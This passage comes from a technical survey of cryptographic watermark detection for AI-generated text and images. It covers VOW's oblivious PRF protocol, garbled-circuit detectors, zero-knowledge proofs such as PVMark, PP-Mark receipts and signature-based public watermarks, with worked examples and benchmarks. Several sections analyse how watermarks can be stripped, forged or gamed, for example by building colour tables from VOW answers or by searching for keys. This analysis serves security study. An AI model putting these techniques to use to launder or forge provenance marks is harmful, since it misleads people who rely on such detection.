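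This construction is called 2HashDH. VOW follows the version that Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues, in *RFC 9497*, specify for general use. The holder and the key owner's detection service exchange two messages:

1. For each x, the holder draws a secret random number r and computes x̃ = H₁(x)ʳ. It sends all the blinded values x̃ together.
2. The service raises each one to the power s and returns ỹ = x̃ˢ, along with a single proof that it used the committed key every time.
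3. The holder checks the proof and stops if it fails.
4. The holder removes the blinding by computing ỹ^(1/r) = H₁(x)ˢ, then applies H₂ to get the colour.

For example, suppose the group consists of the eleven different remainders that powers of 2 leave when divided by 23, with g = 2 and s = 3. The public key is 2³ = 8. If H₁ turns a combination into 4 and the holder draws r = 5, the holder sends 12, the remainder when 4⁵ = 1,024 is divided by 23. The service computes 12³ = 1,728 and returns its remainder, 3. To undo the exponent 5, the holder uses the exponent 9, because 5 × 9 = 45 leaves 1 when divided by 11, the size of the group. The holder computes 3⁹ = 19,683, which leaves 18 when divided by 23. This is correct because 4³ = 64 also leaves 18.

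The service has seen only the number 12. If the hash had been 9 and the holder had drawn r = 2, the holder would also have sent 12, because 9² = 81 leaves a remainder of 12. For each of the ten possible hashes other than 1, exactly one value of r gives 12. The service therefore can't tell which hash the holder started from, however much computing power it has. Real groups have around 2²⁵² elements or more, and the holder draws a new r for every combination.

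### One proof for hundreds of answers

The service must show that it raised every blinded value to the same secret power s that turns g into the public key. It can do this for a single value without revealing s. In the example, it draws a secret random number t = 4 and computes gᵗ = 16 and x̃ᵗ = 13. It hashes these together with the public values to obtain a challenge c, say 6. It then responds with z = t − cs, which is 8 modulo 11.

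The holder then computes 2⁸ × 8⁶ and 12⁸ × 3⁶. The remainders are 16 and 13, the same numbers the service started from, so their hash gives the same challenge. With a wrong answer ỹ, both equations could hold for only one value of c. The service can't choose c, because c comes from a hash of numbers the service has already fixed.

Both parties combine all the blinded values from a text into one number and all the answers into another. They raise each value to its own pseudorandom exponent before multiplying, so that two wrong answers are unlikely to cancel out. A single 64-byte proof about the two combined numbers then covers the whole text, regardless of its length.

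The security analysis of this shortcut is incomplete. Davidson and colleagues state that no analysis is available for their VOPRF with batching or multiple server keys, and Luan and colleagues assume that the batched proof is sound. In RFC 9497, the exponent for each answer depends on the public key and on that answer's position and values, but not on the rest of the batch. A dishonest service could therefore try many wrong answers at each position and look for a set whose errors cancel, and longer texts give it more combinations to try. A holder can avoid this by requesting a separate proof for each answer, which roughly doubles the traffic, adding about 13 kilobytes for 200 tokens.

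### Accuracy, text quality and speed

Once the holder has the colours, it counts the green combinations and runs the exact binomial test on its own computer. For 200 distinct combinations, the threshold is again 131.

Luan and colleagues measured detection rates of 99.4% for 200-token texts and 93.6% for 100-token texts, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, and a bonus of δ = 3. A million unmarked texts produced six false positives (95% confidence interval: two to 14), where the nominal rate would give ten. Looser settings also produced fewer false positives than the nominal rates allow, for example 747 rather than 1,000. This is partly because green counts are whole numbers. A threshold of 131, for instance, allows about seven errors in a million rather than ten. These figures apply to intact text, since paraphrasing removes most of the signal.

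The watermark made the model somewhat worse at tasks where small wording changes matter. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. LeftHash is an older green-list scheme that uses a single token as context.

| Scheme | GSM8K, correct | HumanEval, correct |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 81.1% | 54.9% |
| VOW, δ = 3 | 78.0% | 50.0% |
| VOW, δ = 2.5 | 78.5% | 53.7% |
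| LeftHash | 75.6% | 45.7% |
| SelfHash | 74.4% | 47.0% |

The drop from 54.9% to 50% on HumanEval is only eight of 164 tasks, which could easily be chance. The GSM8K result is less likely to be chance because it covers more than 1,300 problems. Any loss comes from favouring green tokens rather than from the cryptography, because the owner computes the colours directly when generating text. Lowering the bonus to 2.5 reduced the detection rate at 200 tokens only to 98.7%.

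Detection on a 500-token text took 62 milliseconds of computation, not counting network delays. LeftHash, which hides nothing, took 118 milliseconds on the same machine. The total traffic was about 13.5 times the size of the text, because each distinct combination takes 32 bytes in each direction, while an English token is only four or five characters long. For 500 tokens, the traffic is about 32 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph on a website.

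### What VOW guarantees

Luan and colleagues define three security goals. Each protects someone who wants to rely on the result and assumes that the owner has published a valid setup record.

*Input privacy* means that the service cannot distinguish two texts with the same number of distinct combinations, even if it deviates from the protocol. The service learns that number and may also see who is asking and when. The blinding hides everything else, even from a future attacker with a recording of the exchange and unlimited computing power. However, Friedrichs, Lehmann and Özbay (2025) found in *Game Changer* that 2HashDH does not meet the strongest privacy definition they compared. This doesn't contradict the proof for VOW, which covers only what the service sees during the exchange.

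*Detection soundness* means that the holder will almost never accept a result other than the one determined by the setup record. A dishonest service can refuse to answer or send a bad proof, but then the holder gets no result. Whether the proof passes depends only on the messages exchanged, so the service learns nothing about the text from a failure. It therefore cannot mount an equivalent of the selective-failure attack on garbled circuits, in which a corrupted row causes a failure for some texts but not others.

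*Transferable evidence* means that the holder can later convince someone else. It keeps a transcript with the blinded values, the answers, the proof, the random numbers r and the result. A reviewer who has the text, the transcript and the setup record then makes four checks:

1. The owner's signature on the setup record is valid, and the transcript refers to that record.
2. The combinations in the text match the transcript one to one, and blinding each with its recorded r gives the recorded x̃.
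3. The proof is valid under the owner's public key.
4. Unblinding the answers and repeating the count gives the recorded result.

The reviewer doesn't need the watermark key or any help from the provider, who might by then be the opposing party in a lawsuit. The holder can't fake a result, because a transcript that passes these checks gives the correct result for the text presented. In the terms used here, detection is publicly runnable with the service's help, and the result is publicly checkable by anyone the holder shows the text to. Because the holder must show the text, the evidence is of little use when even a judge isn't allowed to read it.

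A valid transcript also does not prevent selective reporting. A company that wants a negative result can submit a short excerpt, in which the watermark is harder to detect, and one that wants a positive result can try several providers' records and keep only the one that passes. Luan and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the document and the setup record before testing. Even then, a positive result indicates that the declared model produced the text only if nobody else had the key and the writer did not use the detector's output to choose the words.

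### How well the key is protected

None of the three goals concerns the watermark key, and the paper's model assumes an honest holder. The VOPRF protects the key. A dishonest holder can send any group elements, but under the usual assumption about 2HashDH, it cannot use the answers to compute the function on more inputs than it has queried.

The answers weaken the key slightly. Davidson and colleagues cite attacks that reduce its security by log₂(Q)/2 bits after Q evaluations. An attacker who obtained a billion evaluations, enough for five million 200-token texts, would reduce a 128-bit security level to about 113 bits, which is still far beyond what anyone can break. Where this loss matters, the specification suggests limiting queries, changing keys or using a larger group.

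Quantum computers are a more serious long-term threat. Yang and colleagues note that 2HashDH is insecure against them. An attacker with a large quantum computer could calculate s from the public key in the setup record, without contacting the detection service. The attacker could then remove or forge marks on all text under that key, including text published years earlier. Past queries would stay private, because the blinding doesn't depend on a hard problem.

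Yang and colleagues propose a replacement that appears to resist quantum attacks. Their version that protects against malicious parties needs about 12 megabytes for set-up and 1.9 kilobytes per evaluation, or about 0.4 megabytes for 200 tokens. The parties can spread the set-up over many queries. A provider would have to use the new function when inserting the watermark. The function goes back to a 1988 proposal by Damgård, but attempts to break it have become common only recently.

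### The same function inside a garbled circuit

A garbled circuit can also serve as an OPRF if it computes a keyed function such as AES and gives the result to the client. In *SoK*, Casacuberta, Hesse and Lehmann (2022) sort OPRFs into four families, one of which consists of such general-purpose constructions. VOW belongs to the hashed Diffie-Hellman family, which uses the algebraic structure of the function.

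*PrivacyGo* (2025), a protocol for measuring the effect of advertisements, includes both a Diffie-Hellman and a garbled-circuit oblivious pseudorandom function. Its traffic per evaluation depends only on the size of a group element in the Diffie-Hellman version, but is proportional to the number of gates in the garbled-circuit version. With half gates, one AES evaluation requires about 164 kilobytes of traffic, compared with 64 bytes in VOW.

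A garbled detector sends less data if its pseudorandom function has fewer AND gates. Kales, Rechberger and colleagues (2019), in *Mobile Private Contact Discovery at Scale*, built a system that lets phone users find out which of their contacts use a messaging service without uploading their address books. They replaced AES, which takes 5,120 AND gates per evaluation, with a version of the cipher LowMC that takes 624. The same change would reduce the traffic of a garbled detector for 200 tokens from about 33 megabytes to about 4, which is still about 300 times as much as VOW sends. LowMC is also a riskier choice than AES, because its designers have had to revise the number of rounds after new attacks.

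The special-purpose protocol also needs less computation. Faller, Ottenhues and Ottenhues (2023), in *Composable Oblivious Pseudo-Random Functions via Garbled Circuits*, measured 19 milliseconds for an optimised garbled evaluation and 0.36 milliseconds for 2HashDH, though they advise treating the benchmarks with caution. A garbled version with quantum-resistant oblivious transfer took 72 milliseconds, so protection against quantum computers is feasible for this design too.

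Neither garbled system protects the client against a malicious server. Kales and colleagues argue that a messaging company has good reason to be honest because users would leave if they caught it cheating. A watermark provider may have more to gain from a false answer. Faller and colleagues leave security against a malicious server as an open problem and report that maliciously secure garbling alone is not enough. But the problem they describe arises under a strict security definition meant for uses such as password protocols. For watermark detection, authenticated garbling would probably be enough if the circuit also checked that the key matched a public commitment. Hashing the key once with SHA-256 would add about 0.7 megabytes with half-gates garbling.

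| | VOW | Garbled detector |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic for 200 tokens | about 13 kB | about 33 MB with AES |
| Dishonest key owner | Proof exposes wrong answers | Needs authenticated garbling and a key check |
| What the key owner learns | Number of distinct combinations | Text length, which padding can hide |
| What the holder learns | Colour of every combination | Only the decision, if the parties agree |
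| Evidence for outsiders | Text, transcript and setup record | None in the basic protocol |
| Suitable detectors | Separate keyed values for each token | Any, if the circuit is small enough |

Padding is difficult in VOW because the reviewer requires the text to match the transcript exactly. A holder who added dummy combinations to hide the text's length would have no valid record.

### Why the cheaper protocol gives away more

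VOW saves so much traffic because the joint computation ends once the holder has the function's values. The holder can then count them and compare the count with the threshold in a few lines of ordinary software. A garbled detector needs only about 200 AND gates for those two steps, but it can't run them privately if the holder already knows the colours. To keep the colours hidden, it must also compute them inside the circuit, which takes more than a million gates.

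A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, whereas VOW's answer for an unmarked 200-token text contains 200 bits that the holder could not have predicted, one for each colour. (The holder gets a long number for each combination, but only whether that number is above or below γ matters.) The holder still can't compute the key or the colour of a combination it hasn't asked about, but it can ask about any combination it chooses, because the service receives only blinded values and can't tell whether they come from a real text.

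This makes it practical to build a table of colours. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and two tokens of context, there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to request, but ordinary writing uses some far more often than others. The colours of the million most common combinations take 64 megabytes at 64 bytes each, and computing them takes about two minutes at VOW's measured speed. A longer context makes such a table less useful, but it also means that changing one word changes more of the surrounding colours, so light editing weakens the mark more. Luan and colleagues chose two tokens as a compromise.

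Someone with the table can see which words carry the watermark and look up replacements. Without the key, the researchers used VOW's answers to assemble texts that passed the test.

With a garbled detector, a holder can still work out colours by changing one word at a time and repeating the test, but each new colour takes a separate query with a new 33-megabyte circuit, about half a million times as much traffic as in VOW. The owner can also limit queries more strictly, since an honest user needs only one per text. In VOW, the owner has to allow hundreds of evaluations per text, and someone building a table can make as many requests as an honest user with a long document.

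The colours also make VOW's results easy to check. The holder and any later reviewer can recompute the decision because they have every value that went into it. If the protocol hid those values, the holder and reviewer would need another proof that the count was correct.

### Detectors that VOW cannot handle

VOW requires a watermark in which each token's contribution depends only on the key, the token and its context. The original green list does not qualify, because it shuffles the whole vocabulary. VOW also cannot detect a watermark already made with another keyed function, even if it meets this requirement, because the service can only evaluate 2HashDH.

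SynthID-Text is nearly compatible with oblivious detection, because one 512-bit output of the function in RFC 9497 could supply all the secret bits its tournament needs for a token. A provider could therefore design a tournament watermark for oblivious detection, though Luan and colleagues built only the green-list version.

Revealing each value separately is acceptable only if there are too many possible inputs for the holder to query them all. If a text watermark used one fixed green list for every context, a holder could obtain the colours of all 50,000 tokens with 3.2 megabytes of traffic. Basic Gaussian Shading, an image watermark, uses a fixed pattern of 16,384 signs as its key. If one query revealed where the noise in the holder's picture matched that pattern, the holder could work out the whole key.

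Other image detectors have no suitable keyed function to evaluate. In a pseudorandom code, the key determines which three positions belong to each parity check, so the image's holder doesn't know which signs to combine and submit. A secret extractor network computes its output from the whole image through many layers of multiplications. For these detectors, the two parties have to compute more jointly, using a garbled circuit, oblivious transfer or secret sharing.

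## Proving a detection result to people who took no part

Suppose a newspaper tests a leaked memo with a garbled circuit and learns that it carries a provider's watermark. The newspaper can't prove this to its readers, even if it saved every message from the exchange. Anyone could have made such a recording alone by drawing a random key, garbling the detector and playing both parts. A dishonest newspaper could also make one by running the simulator from the security proof for Yao's protocol with whatever answer it likes.

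If the provider signed its messages, the newspaper could no longer invent them. A judge could rerun the newspaper's side of the protocol and confirm what the provider's circuit returned for the memo. But the judge still wouldn't know whether the provider entered the key it uses to mark its text, or whether the circuit was a watermark detector, since a malicious garbler can substitute another function.

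### A published commitment to the key

A provider can publicly commit to its key without revealing it, for example by publishing a hash of the key combined with a random string. The hash hides the key, and the provider can't switch keys later because finding another key with the same hash is infeasible. Outsiders also need to know which detector and threshold apply, and need a proof that the provider ran that detector with the committed key.

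The provider has to publish the commitment before the disputed text exists. Otherwise it could search for a key that flags the text. With the threshold of 131 green tokens in 200, a random key flags an unmarked text about seven times in a million, so the search would take about 145,000 attempts on average. That is around 29 million hashes, which a laptop can compute in minutes. If the provider could also choose the green fraction or the context length afterwards, it would have more combinations to try. VOW's setup record prevents this by fixing all the settings in advance.

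### The correlation test of 2001

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret behind it. Researchers applied these proofs to watermarks long before generative AI, so that copyright holders could prove they owned pictures.

The first attempts leaked information. Scott Craver hid the real watermark in a list of fakes that the detector would also find in the picture. The real one was a number aᵉ modulo a prime, and only the owner knew the exponent e. In each round of the proof, the owner disguised every number on the list by multiplying it by a random power of a, then shuffled the list. The verifier flipped a coin and asked for either all the random powers or the exponent of one disguised number. A cheating owner could prepare for one request but not both, and so would pass 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. Adelsbach,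 Katzenbeisser and Sadeghi point out in *Cryptography Meets Watermarking* that an attacker can remove the listed marks one at a time until the proof fails, which takes on average only half as many attempts as there are marks.

Adelsbach and Sadeghi (2001), in *Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection and Proof of Ownership*, gave the first protocols with a security proof. Their main example is a watermark that slightly changes the k strongest frequency components of a picture. Let D₁, …, D_k be these components and w₁, …, w_k the secret watermark, all rounded to whole numbers. The detector accepts if

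(Σ Dᵢwᵢ) / √(Σ Dᵢ²) ≥ δ,

where δ is the threshold. To avoid the division and the square root, the protocol uses A = Σ Dᵢwᵢ and B = δ² Σ Dᵢ², and tests whether A² − B is at least zero.

The owner commits to each wᵢ by publishing g^wᵢ · h^rᵢ modulo n, where g, h and n are public numbers and rᵢ is random. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, and raising one to the power Dᵢ multiplies its value by Dᵢ. The verifier has the picture, so it can calculate a commitment to A without learning A. The owner then supplies a commitment to A² and proves in zero knowledge that it contains the square of A. The verifier divides this by a commitment to B to get a commitment to A² − B, and the owner proves that A² − B is not negative.

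For example, if D = (5, −3, 4), w = (2, −1, 1) and δ = 2, then A = 17 and B = 4 × 50 = 200, so A² − B = 89 and the picture passes. Reversing all the signs in w gives A = −17, and the picture still passes, although its correlation with the watermark is now strongly negative. Adelsbach and colleagues later fixed this by also requiring the owner to prove that A is not negative.

To prove that a watermark is absent, the owner can show that A² − B is negative. Whether the owner proves presence or absence, the verifier learns only the decision. Adelsbach and Sadeghi mention a faster version that reveals A² − B itself, but warn that repeated use would enable attacks on the watermark.

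An interactive zero-knowledge proof, like a garbled circuit, convinces only the verifier who took part. That verifier chose random challenges the owner couldn't predict, but someone who knows the challenges in advance can fake the exchange. The standard remedy, which VOW uses, is to derive the challenges by hashing the owner's earlier messages. Anyone can then check the finished proof, but its secrecy depends on treating the hash as a random function.

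Adelsbach and Sadeghi rely on a registration centre for the commitments. It creates the watermark, inserts it into the picture and signs a certificate containing the owner's name, the threshold and commitments to the watermark and the original picture. The owner can later prove ownership to anyone without the centre's help. Without the commitment to the original, an owner could insert its certified watermark into somebody else's picture and claim that too.

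### PVMark's proof for language-model text

The correlation test consists of additions and multiplications, but a green-list detector also needs a keyed hash for every token. Duan and colleagues use newer proof systems that cover any computation expressed as equations between numbers modulo a large prime, in their case one of 254 bits. In one of these systems, each equation has the form

s_L·x_L + s_R·x_R + s_O·x_O + s_M·x_L·x_R + s_C·c = 0.

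Here x_L and x_R are the inputs, x_O is the output and c is a constant. The s values select the operation. Setting s_L = s_R = 1 and s_O = −1, with the rest at zero, makes the equation an addition, while s_M = 1 and s_O = −1 make it a multiplication. The text, the settings and the number of green tokens are public, and the key is private. The equations cover four kinds of step:

- *Hashing*: each token's pseudorandom number is the hash of the key, the context and the token.
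- *Comparison*: a token counts as green if its number is below γ times the prime. Numbers modulo a prime have no natural order, so the prover shows that the difference between the two values, suitably shifted, fits into a limited number of bits. Checking eight bits at a time against a table of the numbers 0 to 255 takes about 32 lookups instead of some 250 single-bit checks.
- *Summation*: each token has a flag of 0 or 1 that must agree with the comparison, and the flags must add up to the published count.
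- *Mapping*: some watermarks carry a message, such as a user number, and use a secret table to assign tokens to positions in it. The owner hashes all the entries, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. It publishes the root and later proves that each entry it used belongs to the table. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes about 17 hashes per lookup.

The comparison rule, as printed, is reliable only for numbers below about a third of the prime. Hash values range up to the prime, so an implementation has to split them into shorter pieces before comparing them.

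More seriously, the proof does not check that the owner used the key it committed to during set-up. Duan and colleagues rely on that published commitment to stop an owner from disowning a harmful text by testing it with a different key, but the commitment is not among the proof's public inputs, and no equation compares it with the key. An owner who followed the printed algorithm could therefore use any key, including one found by searching. To fix this, the proof should also show that the key hashes to the published commitment. One more hash adds little to a proof that already covers hundreds.

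The green count is public, so the verifier learns how far a text is from the threshold. If the owner proved results for texts chosen by strangers, it would therefore be running a detector oracle.

### Changes to the watermark

A provider that wants such proofs must insert its watermark differently from the start. For green lists, Duan and colleagues replace the shuffled vocabulary with the pointwise rule described earlier. If the context is a single token, they also merge the two hashes per token into one. In their version of SynthID-Text, each of the 30 tournament layers has a hash that gives a 1 if it falls in the lower half of the range and a 0 otherwise. A proof therefore covers at least 30 hashes per token.

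Ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256 fit badly into these equations because they work on individual bits and their output range doesn't match the prime. SHA-256 produces numbers up to 2²⁵⁶, about 5.3 times the prime. After reduction modulo the prime, each value in the lowest 29% of the range occurs six times for every five occurrences of a higher value. With a green fraction of 25%, about 28% of tokens would be green, so unmarked texts would look slightly marked. In the researchers' tests, SHA-256 failed a uniformity test by a wide margin, while the special-purpose hashes MiMC, Poseidon and Poseidon2 passed in about 99% of runs. Detection and text quality stayed almost the same after the changes.

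### Folding many tokens into one proof

Because the detector repeats the same computation for every token, PVMark's fastest version for longer texts uses folding, a technique from the Nova proof system. Folding merges two sets of equations into one using a random number, so the prover has to prove only that the merged equations hold and that each merger was done correctly.

Take the equations 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20, and let r be 10. Adding ten times each number in the second equation to its counterpart in the first gives 42, 53 and 206. The product 42 × 53 is 2,226, not 206, because multiplying out the sums creates cross terms. Folding therefore uses a relaxed equation,

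a × b = μc + ν,

where μ = 1 + r = 11 and ν collects the cross terms: 10 × (2×5 + 4×3 − 20 − 6) = −40. Now 11 × 206 − 40 is 2,226, as required. If the second equation had falsely claimed that 4 × 5 = 21, the two sides would differ by 100. A cheating prover can't make the error disappear because it doesn't control r.

Nova normally publishes the result after each step, which would show how many green tokens each part of the text contains. PVMark publishes a hash of the running count instead. The hash also includes a secret, since otherwise anyone could find a count as small as 37 by trying every possibility.

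Set-up and proving with folding took about 16 seconds for a 200-token green-list text and 32 seconds for SynthID-Text on a server with a graphics card. For 2,000 tokens, the times rose to 30 and 175 seconds. Checking a proof took under two seconds in every system that Duan and colleagues tried. Proofs for 200 tokens in the green-list scheme were between 0.8 and 14 kilobytes, and those made with folding were about 10 kilobytes. A garbled circuit for the same text needs about 33 megabytes because neither party may see the other's input, whereas PVMark's prover has both the key and the text, so it can do all the work on its own machine.

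In *Proving AI Authorship Without Revealing the Watermark* (2026), the blockchain technology company Nethermind announces zkWM, a much faster system for green-list text. It reports that proving and verifying texts of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens takes 305 to 455 milliseconds on a desktop processor. PVMark took about 30 seconds for a text of similar length. zkWM can prove presence or absence, and its proofs establish that the green count exceeds the threshold, that each token belongs to its claimed list and that nobody has added or removed tokens. Nethermind leaves the construction and the benchmark method to a separate technical note. The reference to claimed lists and the benchmarks by vocabulary size suggest that zkWM looks tokens up in committed lists instead of hashing every context, which would explain much of the difference in speed. If the lists were the same for every context, an attacker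 would have far fewer colours to learn.

### Proofs for secret neural networks

Meta's Stable Signature is an image watermark whose secret is an extractor network. *Provable Watermark Extraction* (Bagad, Domb and colleagues) describes a proof that covers this whole network, which has nine convolution layers and takes pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. The owner commits to the network's weights when it publishes the watermarking system, so that it cannot later pick weights that extract a desired string of bits from any picture. For each disputed picture, the owner proves that the committed network extracts a particular string.

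The proof doesn't repeat every multiplication. A convolution slides a small filter over its input, which amounts to multiplying two polynomials. If the filter is (1, 2) and the input is (3, 4, 5), then

(1 + 2x)(3 + 4x + 5x²) = 3 + 10x + 13x² + 10x³.

A verifier can test this by choosing a random x. At x = 10, the left side is 21 × 543 = 11,403, and the right side is also 11,403. Two different polynomials have equal values at only a few points, so a wrong result would almost certainly fail the test. In the actual protocol, a commitment keeps the filter hidden, and the owner proves the filter's value at the chosen point.

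One proof took 5.4 minutes on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, which is slow for routine screening but acceptable for a court case. Bagad and colleagues expect further optimisation to shorten this time considerably. By comparison, a garbled circuit would need more than a terabyte of data for a single large convolution layer.

RoSeMary applies zero-knowledge proofs to a neural watermark for computer code. It can verify a snippet within 120 milliseconds.

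### A receipt made at generation

In all these systems the owner has to produce a new proof whenever somebody disputes a text or picture. Ko and Kim (2026), in *PP-Mark*, have the provider issue a proof when it generates the image instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider hashes the prompt, random seed, model name and picture size, then hashes the result together with its secret key to get a public value b.
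2. The value b determines a pattern of plus and minus signs. The software shifts the image's starting noise in the direction of these signs and generates the picture.
3. The provider records the noise at 1,000 positions and publishes one hash that commits to all the records.
4. It issues a receipt proving that b comes from its key and that 32 of the records follow the watermarking rule. A hash that depends on the finished picture and the committed records selects the 32.

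If 125 of the 1,000 records broke the rule, a random selection of 32 would miss all of them 1.3% of the time.

A verifier can test a picture in two ways. In Score mode, the verifier recovers the starting noise and measures how well it matches the signs derived from b. This needs no secret and takes 0.72 seconds. The threshold of 2.47 wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked pictures, while marked ones from Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 25.7 on average and never below 17.4. Score mode still recognised 94% of marked pictures after heavy JPEG compression. But anyone can compute the sign pattern, and when Ko and Kim adjusted unmarked pictures by at most two brightness levels out of 255, 76% of them passed the test.

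Accept mode also requires a valid receipt for the exact pixels. It rejected all the adjusted pictures, but it also rejects copies that were compressed or cropped with no intent to deceive. The table shows how long different proof systems take to produce a receipt. The 17-second time for the newest version is projected, but its size was measured.

| Proof system | Time to issue | Receipt size |
|---|---|---|
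| SP1, version 5 | 48.6 s | 40.7 MB |
| SP1, version 6.3.1 | about 17 s | 2.8 MB |
| PLONK | 313 s | 3.9 kB |
| Groth16 | 438 s | 1.5 kB |

An ordinary digital signature on the picture's hash would also expose any change to the pixels. Ko and Kim acknowledge that a signature is simpler and preferable if people trust the signer. The receipt is supposed to add protection against a provider that certifies a picture without watermarking it.

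A dishonest provider could still certify a genuine photograph as its own output. It knows its own key, so it can pick a new seed, calculate b and prepare 1,000 correct records without using them to generate anything. Only the score connects these records to a picture. Ko and Kim estimate that about 70 in 10,000 random values of b give an unrelated picture a passing score, so the provider would need around 140 attempts. Ko and Kim's experiment and security theorem cover only attackers without the key. A threshold of 10 would stop this random search, since the best of 10,000 values averaged only 3.88, and it would still accept every unedited marked picture in the Stable Diffusion 2.1 test. But the provider could also adjust the photograph's pixels to raise its score before issuing the receipt.

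If the key leaks, anyone can issue receipts in the provider's name. Ko and Kim recommend changing keys regularly and publishing a list of revoked ones. Revoking a key also invalidates the genuine receipts made with it, so changing keys more often reduces the number lost.

### Who takes part and who sees the content

| System | Needed for a test | Who sees the content | Can outsiders check absence? |
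|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuit | Key owner and content holder | Content holder | No, nor presence |
| VOW | Key owner and content holder, but no one for later reviews | Content holder and reviewers | Yes |
| Proof of detection, such as PVMark | Key owner, once per text or picture | Key owner and verifiers | Yes |
| PP-Mark receipt | No one after generation | Key owner at generation, then verifiers | No |

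PVMark suits an owner that wants to prove its claim in court, but it is less useful against an unwilling owner, which can refuse to produce a proof. A PP-Mark receipt avoids this problem once the provider has issued it, but anyone can delete the receipt from a picture, so no one can infer a picture's origin from a missing receipt.

A proof of absence shows only that a text scores below the detection threshold under one committed key. A provider that has used ten keys would have to supply ten proofs, and outsiders would have to trust that it had used no other keys.

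### Keeping the text private as well

A company with a confidential report can't use PVMark, because both the key owner and the verifier need the text. The company could publish a commitment to the text instead. The proof would then have to show that the committed key and the committed text produce the stated result. But neither party knows both secrets, so neither can make this proof alone.

The two parties could run the proving software as a two-party computation. This would be slow, because proving takes about 16 seconds for 200 tokens even without any protection, while the detector takes a tiny fraction of a second.

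A garbled circuit can provide weaker evidence with less work. The circuit first checks both commitments, then runs the detector. Hashing the text and the key with SHA-256 adds about 6 megabytes, for a total of about 39. Before the holder evaluates the circuit, the owner signs a statement containing both commitments, the hashes of the two possible output labels, and the meaning of each label. The holder can obtain only one of these labels, so revealing it later shows what the circuit returned. The owner need not learn the result. Authenticated garbling would protect the holder against an owner that garbled a different circuit. But outsiders must assume that the owner and holder are not colluding, because together they could sign any statement and reveal either label. That assumption is reasonable if they are opponents in a lawsuit, but not if they are business partners.

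A full proof is easier with VOW because the holder has both the text and the full transcript of the exchange, so it can make a zero-knowledge proof alone. The proof would show that the committed text produced this exchange and contains at least 131 green combinations, without revealing the text or the colours to a reviewer. For 200 combinations, it would need to cover about 400 exponentiations as well as the hashes, far more than PVMark's one or two hashes per token. There seem to be no published measurements of such a system.

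A reviewer who sees only a commitment also needs to know which document it stands for. Otherwise the company could test a harmless memo and present the result as a test of the disputed report. To prevent this, the company could deposit a commitment to the report with a notary or regulator before any dispute, then use the same commitment in the test.

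## Watermarks that can be detected without the secret key

Two-party protocols are necessary only because the detector needs a secret. If a provider could mark text with a secret key and publish a different key for detection, a company could test a confidential report on its own computer. It wouldn't have to contact the provider, and the provider couldn't lie about the result. Duan and colleagues' zero-knowledge proofs still require the key owner to run each test.

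Anyone can check a digital signature with a public key, without the secret key used to create it. The difficulty in using a signature as a watermark is embedding it in the wording of a text or the pixels of an image, and keeping it there when people edit the content.

### A signature hidden in the wording

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide a signature in the text as the model writes it:

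1. The model writes a short opening passage in the usual way.
2. The software hashes this passage and signs the hash with the provider's secret key. The signature is 328 bits long.
3. The software can add 32 bits for error correction. It then XORs the result with another hash of the opening passage so that the bits look random.
4. The model writes the rest in blocks of 16 or 32 characters. The software hashes each block and keeps it only if the hash gives the next one or two bits of the signature. Otherwise the model writes the block again.

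Suppose the next two bits are 1 and 0. The model continues with "a new committee", whose hash gives 0 and 1, so the software discards these words. It keeps the first continuation whose hash gives 1 and 0, which takes four attempts on average. Anyone can detect the mark by hashing the same blocks, recovering the bits and checking the signature against the public key.

In the researchers' experiments, one signature took between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. A green-list watermark needs far less text because its detector can work with weaker evidence. A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 corresponds to only about 17 bits, which is enough if a forger can't test guesses in private. A public detector lets a forger test billions of guesses on their own computer, so the mark has to be as hard to guess as a cryptographic key.

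Packing more bits into each block would shorten the text, but each extra bit doubles the average number of attempts, from 16 at four bits per block to 256 at eight. The model also needs enough plausible wordings to choose from. To fit a signature into 200 tokens, each token would have to carry more than 1.6 bits, which is impossible where only one word is plausible. The error correction lets the software accept wrong blocks in such places, but no more than two per signature.

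### Why one typo is enough

The hash of each block also covers all the earlier blocks that carry signature bits, so changing a letter halfway through makes the remaining 180 of the 360 bits random. About 90 of them come out wrong, but the code can repair only two errors. Even without this chaining, inserting or deleting a letter would shift the boundaries of every later block.

A long text can carry several signatures, and detection needs only one intact copy. But the scheme guarantees detection only if the text contains an unaltered stretch of roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, twice the length of one signature. When Luan and colleagues replaced 30% of the eligible words with synonyms, detection failed. Fairoze and colleagues mention a theoretical construction by Golowich and Moitra that tolerates insertions and deletions, but leave making it practical to future work.

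The signature also covers only the opening passage. Someone could copy this passage and its signature from a genuine text, then have another model write a new continuation that carries the same signature. The scheme's formal guarantee does not rule this out because the two texts share the opening.

Luan and colleagues compared the signature scheme with VOW. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

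| | No watermark | VOW | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts detected | – | 99.4% at 200 tokens | 97.4% at 1,000 tokens |
| Perplexity | 5.10 | 6.71 | 1,885 |
| GSM8K, correct | 81.1% | 78.0% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, correct | 54.9% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Time per generated token | 25 ms | 31 ms | 181 ms |

These results seem to contradict the original paper, in which GPT-4 Turbo rated marked and unmarked texts about equally. But those ratings averaged only 27 to 40 out of 100 for every method, including ordinary generation, and varied so widely that they could have hidden a moderate loss of quality. The test tasks also differed. The original software stops the model from ending its answer until the signature is complete, which does little harm to a long news article. But the answer to a school mathematics problem needs only a few lines, so the near-zero task scores may come partly from forcing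 short answers to run on for a thousand tokens. The perplexity of 1,885 is harder to explain this way, because Luan and colleagues measured it on open-ended text.

### DHMark: a signed registry and many small votes

*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, August 2026) moves the signature out of the text. The issuer, usually the provider, draws a random 32-bit identifier, signs it and publishes the signed record in a registry. The text then only has to carry enough evidence to recognise the identifier.

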